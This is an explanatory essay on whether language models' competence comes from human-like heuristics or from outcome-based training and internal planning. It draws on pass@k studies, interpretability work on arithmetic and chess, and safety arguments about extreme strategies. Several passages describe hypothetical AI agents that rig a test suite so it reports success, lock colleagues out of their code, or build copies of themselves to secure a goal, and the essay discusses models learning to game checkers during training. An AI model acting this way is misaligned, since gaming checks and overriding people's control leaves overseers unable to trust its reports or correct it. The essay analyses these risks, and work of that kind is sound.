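# Do language models' human-like heuristics keep them from extreme strategies?

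## What does it mean to gain competence from human-like heuristics, and what is an extreme strategy?

A large language model learns patterns from a large amount of text and then produces new text. Companies now use these models to build agents, which take a goal in ordinary language and pursue it through a web browser, a code editor or other tools. People in AI safety have long worried that a capable agent will reach its goal by means that no sensible person would use. Some researchers counter that language models get their abilities mainly from human habits of thought, which they absorb from human writing, and will therefore go about most tasks roughly as people do. Judging that claim requires knowing how developers make these models, because only part of the process is learning from people.

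### How developers make a language model

The longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect text from across the internet and train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to make the actual next token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), so a confident wrong guess is penalized heavily and a confident right one hardly at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which will continue a recipe, a legal brief or a forum argument in the style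 of the people who write them, but which has not been trained to be helpful.

Developers then train the base model further, often first on examples of the behaviour they want and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual method. People rank outputs of the model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings and gives any text a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the language model towards text that scores well. People still set the standard, but indirectly, through the reward model's estimate of what they would prefer.

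In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a program rather than a person checks the model's answer to a maths problem or programming task, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. The score does not depend on how a person would have approached the task. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, called chains of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

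An agent needs one more part, a scaffold: a program around the model that calls it repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and subtasks.

### Heuristics and search on the same chessboard

A heuristic is a learned rule that works in a range of familiar situations without computing the consequences of each option. *Embodied Heuristics* discusses psychology's standard example, an outfielder catching a high ball. Experienced players do something close to fixing their eyes on the ball and running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. In principle, they could instead estimate the ball's speed, angle and air resistance and calculate where it will land. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, quoted in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, define a heuristic as "a strategy that ignores part of the information" for speed and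 economy, with little loss of accuracy. The ignored information that matters most here is what would happen next under each option.

Search over outcomes, by contrast, generates candidate plans, predicts their results and chooses a plan by how well those results score on an objective.

Chess allows a direct comparison, because some programs can play with or without searching ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero, a chess program whose policy network looks at a board and gives each move a probability. When AlphaZero played the move its policy network gave the highest probability, it earned a rating of 1777 Elo. When it ran 400 simulations of how play might continue before each move, its rating rose to 2470, and its success rate on chess puzzles rose from 56% to 96%. (A player with a 400-point Elo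 lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker player.) Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative, rose from 2292 to 2858 in the same comparison.

So search adds a lot. But the main result of Ruoss and colleagues pulls the other way. They trained a network on some 15 billion judgements by Stockfish, a strong engine that does search, of how likely each legal move was to win. Their network looks no further ahead than the move in front of it, and yet it reached 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Much of what search discovers can evidently go into a rule. (The case is not a pure one, since the network does give every legal move a score and then takes the highest.)

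One therefore cannot tell from a system's skill alone which procedure produced it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its procedure. A system qualifies only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

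Heuristics need not be human-like. AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), so the heuristics in its policy network did not come from human games. People also do not rely on heuristics alone. Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants, which only carry out rules that evolution selected, with humans, whose brains also search for ways to reach goals and who can therefore do things entirely new to evolution, such as building computers. Human writing contains many products of such planning. A network that learns from it might store the finished plans as rules of thumb, or it might learn to plan.

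### Why strong search worries people

The Alignment Forum's entry on *edge instantiation* describes the classic worry that, for most objectives anyone might write down, the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at a strange extreme of what is possible. In its example, taken from the Sorcerer's Apprentice, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, intending it to use four buckets of water, and the agent floods the building because its objective counted more water as better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains more generally that when a search maximises some features of a solution, it tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. An objective that leaves out dry floors can therefore lead to a flood even if it does not specifically favour flooding.

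Capping the objective or banning particular actions may not prevent extreme strategies. If the objective is 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, extra water adds nothing, but the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers to do the moving, because each ban removes one extreme strategy and leaves the next as the highest-scoring option.

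These are thought experiments, and the entry calls the problem hypothesised. They are also arguments about the maximum of an objective, so they apply to a real system only if some part of it gets near that maximum. According to the entry, one strongly optimising stage anywhere in the process would be enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a system with no such stage, a machine built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules that together keep a house tidy. It works fairly reliably in the settings it was made for, but there is no reason to expect it to find strange new ways of getting the same result. An AI of this sort running a supermarket chain would forecast and strategise like a person trying to make the chain profitable, but it would not try to manipulate everybody's brains. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning was producing something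 closer to the rule-based machine, "at least at present", but added that present systems were not the concern.

Adaptability by itself also doesn't show that a system searches in the worrying way. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagines an assistant that gets around obstacles competently and forms goals from whatever its user asks, but chooses its plans from a set of human-like ones and has no fixed preference about the state of the world that persists across tasks. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which takes the pessimistic side, also grants that the kind of algorithm matters, because "AI" covers everything from route-finding programs to game players to language models, and these differ from one another far more than people do.

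### What makes a strategy extreme

Suppose a software company asks an agent one evening to make a failing test suite pass by morning. A test suite is a set of small programs that run a product's code and check the results. A competent engineer would read the failures, debug what she could and leave a note about whatever still failed. This plan is human-typical, meaning that people in the same role and situation would often choose it. The agent could instead change the test suite so that it reports success whatever the code does, and then keep colleagues from interfering until morning.

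An example with invented numbers shows why a strong search would prefer the second plan. Suppose the objective is the probability that the suite reports a full pass at eight o'clock. Honest debugging might score 0.60, changing the checker 0.97, and changing the checker while locking colleagues out 0.999. A system that picks the maximum will lock colleagues out, even though doing so adds only about three percentage points. The objective doesn't include colleagues' control over their own code, which makes that control one of Russell's unconstrained features.

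An extreme strategy is a plan that meets three conditions: it scores high on the stated objective, people in the same role would almost never choose it, and it overrides other people's interests or control.

- An agent that wipes the company's code by mistake does something rare and harmful, but the suite does not pass. This is a blunder, and making the agent more competent would help.
- An engineer close to a deadline quietly switches off two awkward tests. Her score goes up and her colleagues lose a safeguard they rely on, but plenty of engineers have done it. A faithful imitator of people would sometimes do it too.
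- AlphaZero wins with moves that few humans would consider. They score high and they are rare, and all they cost anyone is a game of chess. A proof by an unheard-of method is in the same position, and most users would be glad to have it.

The middle case is uncomfortable because it means that acting like a person doesn't guarantee acting well. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) similarly argues that humans, who are human-like by definition, still endanger one another when they compete for scarce resources. Rarity also depends on whom one compares the agent with. A security engineer responding to a break-in may be right to lock everybody out. One therefore has to specify the role and situation before counting how many people would choose the plan.

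### The argument and what would test it

The same AI Frontiers essay states the core of the optimistic view, that if a system gets its intelligence mainly from imitating people, its goals and reasoning should roughly resemble theirs. The argument has four premises.

1. A language model's competence comes mainly from human data.
2. What the model absorbs from that data is mostly heuristics.
3. These heuristics carry human-typical choices of means.
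4. Later training, and the composition of many model calls at run time, leave this intact.

The conclusion is that an agent built on such a model will tend to do what a person in its role would do, and will seldom choose an extreme strategy even when one would score higher. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this much further in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They start from the claim that we can predict how such agents behave by describing them in everyday terms, as having beliefs and desires.

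If the first premise is true, models should be more competent where there is more human text to learn from, and to some extent they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. But the study tested knowledge of facts, which a model could hardly get from anywhere else, and the dispute is about skill in reaching goals. A better test is whether a base model, given enough attempts, already solves the problems that the finished model solves. If outcome-based training produces abilities that the base model shows no trace of, that is evidence against the premise.

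The second premise is about mechanism, so behaviour can provide only weak evidence about it. According to the same report, adding irrelevant information to a maths problem can significantly reduce a model's accuracy. We would expect this if the model relied on rules keyed to the surface of a problem, but irrelevant details mislead people too. Stronger evidence has to come from looking inside the network. If researchers found that it represented several possible continuations and compared their results before choosing one, that would count heavily against the premise.

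The third premise needs its own support because heuristics can be strong without coming from people, as AlphaZero's policy network shows. Shard theory, which treats values as learned influences that are active in certain contexts, is one attempt to explain how heuristics lead to choices. The natural way to test whether a model's heuristics are human-like is to give people and models the same decisions and compare how often they choose each option. But agreement on average would be only weak evidence that the model avoids extreme strategies, because such strategies are rare. A model could match people in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred and differ in the one where it had a chance to shut its colleagues out.

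The fourth premise is the most vulnerable to changes in how developers build their systems. AI Frontiers has doubts about the classic worry, but warns that reasoning models may return to the alien style of AlphaZero, because training on checked answers rewards results rather than resemblance to humans. A test suite's result is the kind of check this training uses. If the model changes the checker during training and the suite reports a pass, the algorithm reinforces that behaviour as readily as an honest repair, unless the developers notice. It would count against the premise if such behaviour became more common as outcome-based training continued, or if a scaffold that generates and scores many plans kept finding ones that the model alone would almost never propose. It would support the premise if a model with a great deal of this training could easily change the checker but instead kept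 debugging and left a note in the morning about what still failed.

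## Do language models get their competence from human text or from training on outcomes?

Skilled behaviour almost never arises by chance, so some process must produce it. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (tailcalled, 2023) describes three possible sources. A programmer can notice a common problem and write the solution by hand. A process that responds to consequences, such as evolution, markets or classical reinforcement learning, can find a solution by keeping whatever works. A system can also copy people, who are already capable.

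In tailcalled's account, GPT-3, an early large language model, got its abilities by copying people. Human writing states many facts outright, and it also contains patterns that exist only because the writers had a skill. For example, the correct sum usually follows "2+2", so a network that predicts such text well ends up doing some arithmetic. Tailcalled adds that all capabilities ultimately come from processes that respond to consequences, since the people whom a model copies got theirs that way. This is compatible with the first premise, which concerns only whether the model itself picked up a skill from people who had it or from feedback on its own attempts. The difference matters because people's actions already serve human ends, so in tailcalled's view a system that copies them is more limited in which goals it can serve than a system that searches over outcomes.

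Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers tailcalled's question almost entirely in favour of human text. When a current language model produces an output that forms part of a skilful plan, he argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the explanation is 99% that people would produce such an output in similar circumstances and 1% everything developers do after pretraining. He points out that pretraining turns what a network observes in text directly into what it writes, and that people don't learn this way. Someone who sees an acquaintance take up skateboarding may copy him if she admires him and avoid skateboards if she despises him, whereas a base model imitates text without any such motive.

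### An accounting in bits

Byrnes supports the 99% with an example whose figures he admits he more or less made up. Suppose a user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would write a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on people's preferences to 1%, and outcome-based reinforcement learning to 30%. One can compare the stages by how many times each doubles the probability. A stage that raises it from p to q contributes log₂(q/p) doublings, or bits.

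| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Multiplied by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ | 156.1 |
| Preference training | 1% | 10 | 3.3 |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 30% | 30 | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, and everything after it supplies 8.2. This later share is 5% of the total rather than 1%, but the difference has little effect on Byrnes's argument.

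But a stage's share of the bits is a poor guide to how much it matters in use. Those 8.2 bits multiply the probability by 300, which turns a nearly useless tool that proves the theorem once in a thousand attempts into one that proves it nearly every third time and is worth paying for. The same multiplication would apply equally to a plan that nobody wants. If a base model would interfere with a test suite once in 10,000 attempts, another 8.2 bits would raise that to 3%.

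The 156 bits also overstate the importance of pretraining. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it takes about 15.6 bits to specify one token chosen uniformly at random, so 156 bits are enough to specify only ten. Much of what is attributed to pretraining is the ability to write grammatical sentences, which has little to do with whether an agent approaches a task as a person would.

The example's conclusion depends on the base model's 0.1% chance of success. If that chance had been one in a trillion, later training would have supplied 38 bits, and it would be odd to describe that training as choosing among existing habits. Researchers can measure how often base models solve hard problems. In a footnote, Byrnes cites a study that tried to, but he says he is not sure how far to trust its numbers.

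### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

The study is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Its measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the check. If attempts at a problem succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Byrnes's imaginary base model, with its 0.1%, would have a 23% chance of proving the theorem within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would make it look hopeless. (To reduce noise, Yue and colleagues draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), which is the probability that k of the samples, picked at random, include a correct one.)

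For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually went ahead when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. After 450 training steps, the share it solved in one attempt had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME24, a hard competition exam with 30 questions, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version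 solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

With enough attempts, a model may also reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought that led to correct answers on the hardest AIME24 problems. The base model had at least one valid chain for five of six problems (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model did for four of six.

Their explanation is that a language model chooses among a huge number of possible texts, so an attempt far from its pretrained habits will nearly always be nonsense and fail the check. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the outputs the model produces, and pretraining largely determines those. A program that learns Go from scratch has far fewer moves to choose from, so exploration is practical.

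The abstract slightly overstates what the tables show. On the easier MATH500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 rose from 96.2% before training to 97.2% after 150 steps. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did. The evidence that base models would readily have written the trained models' solutions comes from only two exam questions. Still, the crossover has also appeared in a newer model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

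*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of training. Training improves efficiency if the base model can already solve a problem and the trained model solves it more reliably. It expands capability if the trained model solves a problem that the base model would not solve in any number of attempts. Under this definition, expansion almost never happens, because a language model gives some probability to every token and therefore to every possible proof (unless sampling cuts off the least likely tokens). In practice, a "new" capability is one that the base model was too unlikely to show in a feasible number of attempts. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and bits are a reasonable way to measure it.

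### Better reasoning from the base model itself

If outcome-based training mainly makes likely answers likelier, then raising their probability directly should give much of the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Where a base model gives an answer probability p, their method aims to sample in proportion to p⁴, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. Calculating this over all possible texts is infeasible, so their program writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything from there on. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with odds that depend largely on each version's probability under the model. It repeats this ten times for every 192 tokens, without any program or person checking whether the answer is right.

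This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, with one final answer per problem. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised it to 78.5%. On programming problems, which that training had not covered, the sampler did better, scoring 57.3% against 53.7%. Using the sampler multiplies the number of tokens generated per answer by about nine.

An even simpler change, lowering the sampling temperature (a standard setting) to favour likelier tokens one at a time, raised the model's score on MATH500 to 69.0%, a gain two thirds as large as that from reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence for the first premise, because the procedure uses no information about results apart from the choice of settings. The sampler also moves towards the outputs most typical of the model, which is roughly the opposite of searching for strange plans. The skills are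 modest, though. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this model scored just under 40% with either the sampler or reinforcement learning.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the networks for the difference between base and reasoning models. They collected chains of thought from reasoning models and recorded the networks' internal activations, averaged over each sentence. They then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes such activations with a few active features at a time. For each kind, they searched for a direction in the base model's activations that would prompt the model to take that kind of step. Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Wherever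 the two would choose different next tokens, the program identifies the kind of step the reasoning model is taking and pushes the base model's activations in the corresponding direction.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed an average of 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base model and the reasoning model, while intervening on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Pushing the base model in random directions instead made it perform worse than it did unaided. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that, during reinforcement learning, a model mainly learns when to use reasoning steps that it could already perform.

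They got a very different figure, 11%, for four models made by distillation, which means training a model to copy a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation seems to teach new steps, or at least to make changes that the method cannot reproduce. Yue and colleagues found the same contrast in a different way. In their tests, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model clearly outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

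The hybrid depends on the reasoning model at every token to decide whether to intervene and how, so the 76% doesn't mean that a base model could do three quarters of the job by itself. The recovered share also shrinks on harder problems. For the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, it was 94% on grade-school word problems and 60% on MATH500. Training on outcomes taught the reasoning model good timing, which matters a lot in mathematics.

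### Where training on outcomes adds a skill

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore tracks only the problems that the base model failed to solve at the start. A non-trivial fraction of them became solvable during RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another name for outcome-based reinforcement learning), including some from a benchmark not used in training. Luck could account for part of this. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in one round of 256 attempts and a 23% chance of being solved in the next, even with no training in between.

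Another experiment in the same work is harder to explain by luck. When the model learned only from problems on which all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Learning from problems it already solved more often could lower pass@256. Some of the narrowing in Yue and colleagues' results may come from training a model on problems it can already solve.

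The order of training also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on worked solutions produced the familiar pattern of better pass@1 and little or no gain at larger k. When applied directly after pretraining, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning has already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions, leaving little to discover. However, 32 attempts is a weak test, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more than that to catch up.

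With ordinary maths problems, it is hard to know which skills a model had before reinforcement learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, use an artificial task in which a model predicts what given functions will do to a string of characters. If g moves every letter one place along the alphabet and f reverses the string, a model has to work out f(g("cat")) by turning "cat" into "dbu" and then into "ubd". It may manage each operation separately and still fail to combine them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

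Later work only partly supports this. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses the same 24 string functions, adds ten ways of passing results between them and trains models on compositions of depth three. Reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on unseen compositions at several depths. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. Its problems chain calculations in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. If the fine-tuning had included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

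A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a composition the model never gets right. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four string functions never got accuracy above 3%. A preliminary stage that taught the model to compose functions from examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget of the direct attempt. This fits what the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as the current consensus, that reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent where the base model already succeeds and may bring out new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

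What developers reward also matters. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on individual skills but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a qualitatively new strategy.

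So far, training on outcomes seems much better at teaching models to combine familiar steps than to invent unfamiliar ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan to fake a test result and lock out colleagues requires only opening a file, editing a test and changing who has access to a folder, all of which engineers do every week.

### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many trained them on mathematics for a few hundred steps. Leading laboratories train much larger models on a wider range of tasks.

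Model size alone may not change this conclusion much. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, the model's pass@1024 rose, the kind of expansion that Yue and colleagues did not find. Pass@1024 then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. *Ring-Zero* interprets the early rise as the model discovering reasoning patterns that had been dormant since pretraining. If so, even this expansion drew on what the base model had learned from text, though it is hard to distinguish a dormant pattern from a very improbable one.

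The training recipe is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Developers often combine reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, and Venhoff and colleagues tested one model trained this way, QwQ-32B. For that model, the hybrid recovered only about 20% of the gap, roughly as much as for the larger distilled models. The 76% figure may therefore apply only to models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and few commercial models are. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures could instead reflect a weakness in their method.

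Distillation also makes the two sources harder to separate. The distilled model in Yue and colleagues' comparison learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the text it imitated was partly a product of training on outcomes. If developers put such chains of thought into pretraining data, a base model will pass a pass@k test using some skills that did not come from people. The test measures what a model could do before its own reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether people or other models wrote the text that the model learned from.

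The amount of computation that laboratories devote to each stage would be an imperfect guide to where competence comes from. Byrnes grants that outcome-based reinforcement learning now uses a substantial amount, but he believes that most of it goes into generating attempts and that it produces relatively few changes to the weights. He gives no figures, and he thinks his rule of thumb might fail if laboratories scale this training up far enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a growing role for later training, which suggests movement in that direction.

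Frontier models increasingly work as agents on tasks with many steps, where there is less evidence. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to find and combine information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's score with one attempt matched its base model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen. *KARL* takes this as evidence that the agent learned more than its base model knew. But the base model had eight times as many attempts in both comparisons, so the results are about what one would expect if training had only made the agent eight times as efficient. Sixteen attempts are also too few to rule out the base model overtaking the agent when both are given more. *KARL* also reports that the agent began to solve training prompts on which it had previously failed, which is more suggestive, though, as before, some of these successes may be luck.

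Long tasks could in any case turn a mere gain in reliability into something that looks entirely new. Take a task of 200 steps, all of which must go right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 7 times in 10 billion attempts. At 99% per step it will finish 13% of the time. The change is worth only 0.14 bits at each step, but over the whole task it adds up to 27.5 bits, more than three times what Byrnes allowed for all training after pretraining. (Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller.)

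For the frontier agents of 2026, Byrnes's 99% is therefore probably about right for individual steps but too high for their ability to complete a long plan. The base model in this example already took the right step nine times out of ten, but an experiment with 256 or even 1,024 attempts would not show that it could finish the task at all.

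## Do language models compute with heuristics, or do they plan internally?

A model that learned nearly everything from human writing may still have learned to plan. Reasoning models visibly plan in their chains of thought. The premise that models absorb mostly heuristics also applies to the forward pass, the single run of the input through the network's layers that produces each token. This computation is harder to observe than a chain of thought.

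### How to recognise planning inside a network

A chess-playing network plans if it represents a possible future position, evaluates it, and uses that evaluation in choosing its move. Researchers can test for this influence by altering the representation and checking whether the move changes as expected. Searching over outcomes also requires comparing several options.

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. But a probe can wrongly suggest that a model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model has no need to plan.

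Activation patching is a stricter test. Researchers run the network on two different inputs, copy the activations at one location from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the network was using what it stored there.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Some of the clearest evidence for heuristics comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four pretrained language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without extra training in arithmetic. A model could do this by remembering the answer, by using a general procedure such as column subtraction, or by something in between.

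To find which parts of the network do arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". They found that a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the network produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, these components accounted for 96% of the full model's performance. About 200 neurons in each of those feed-forward layers, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

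They then recorded how strongly each of these neurons fired for different pairs of numbers, and most of the patterns were simple. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the tokens for numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example by firing when the first is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such patterns.

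The network can produce 158 without any single neuron computing it. Suppose that, besides the neuron for 150 to 180, one hypothetical neuron boosts results from 130 to 160 and another boosts results ending in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, so it has the highest total when the network adds up their contributions.

To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched them off. Silencing all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applies, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several other rules still favoured the right answer. They also worked out which rules should matter for each prompt and silenced only the neurons that follow them. This lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons that follow irrelevant rules.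 In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published snapshots from its training, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every snapshot tested, so the rules had not replaced some earlier method.

The model's errors fit this account too. On prompts it got wrong, there were on average more matching neurons than on prompts it got right, but together they pushed the correct answer slightly less. A general procedure for subtraction would not fail in this way. (Nikankin and colleagues caution that they could only look for patterns a person would recognise, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.)

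A model's heuristics can differ from the ones people use. Researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it got its answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned the answers and how people explain them from human text, but had developed a different way to compute them during training. So evidence that a model uses heuristics isn't evidence that it uses human ones, even if people wrote everything it learned from.

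Arithmetic is also a poor test for planning, because a sum has one right answer and no options whose consequences need comparing. The same goes for another team's finding about the board game Othello, which Nikankin and colleagues mention. That team studied a network with the architecture of a language model, trained only on lists of moves to predict which moves were legal next. The team found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

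Together, those local rules can maintain a representation of the whole board that the network then uses. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the Othello network represents the board in terms of "my colour" and "opponent's colour", and that they could control its behaviour by altering this representation with simple vector arithmetic. But the representation is of the current board, and a network that only has to list legal moves gains little from looking ahead.

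### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess rewards thinking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without the search program that normally surrounds it. The network handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so researchers can look for information about a future move on the squares where that move would take place.

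Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

The first test was to patch in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%.

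They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A reduction of that size would, for example, lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

There is evidence that the network also assesses the future position. Leela has dozens of attention heads that each follow the moves of one type of piece. A knight head, for example, links a square to all the squares a knight could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the follow-up square. In the example, this should keep the network from detecting that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. The log odds of the best move fell by at least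 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela looks ahead along one line of play, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, provides evidence that the network considers multiple sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solution Leela "forgets", and concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead on those puzzles. A network can thus plan internally and still sometimes choose its moves by habit.

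Leela isn't a language model and didn't learn from people, but like language models, it learned by imitation. Its developers trained this version to match the results of searches that an earlier Leela had run, and it learned to look ahead. A language model could in principle learn to plan in the same way, by imitating people who plan. Ruoss and colleagues trained another chess network on Stockfish's judgements, and it reached grandmaster level without a search program. Because it resembles Leela in architecture and strength, Jenner and colleagues think it may also look ahead internally. If so, its rating is weaker evidence that rules can replace search than it first appears.

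### Rhymes chosen in advance

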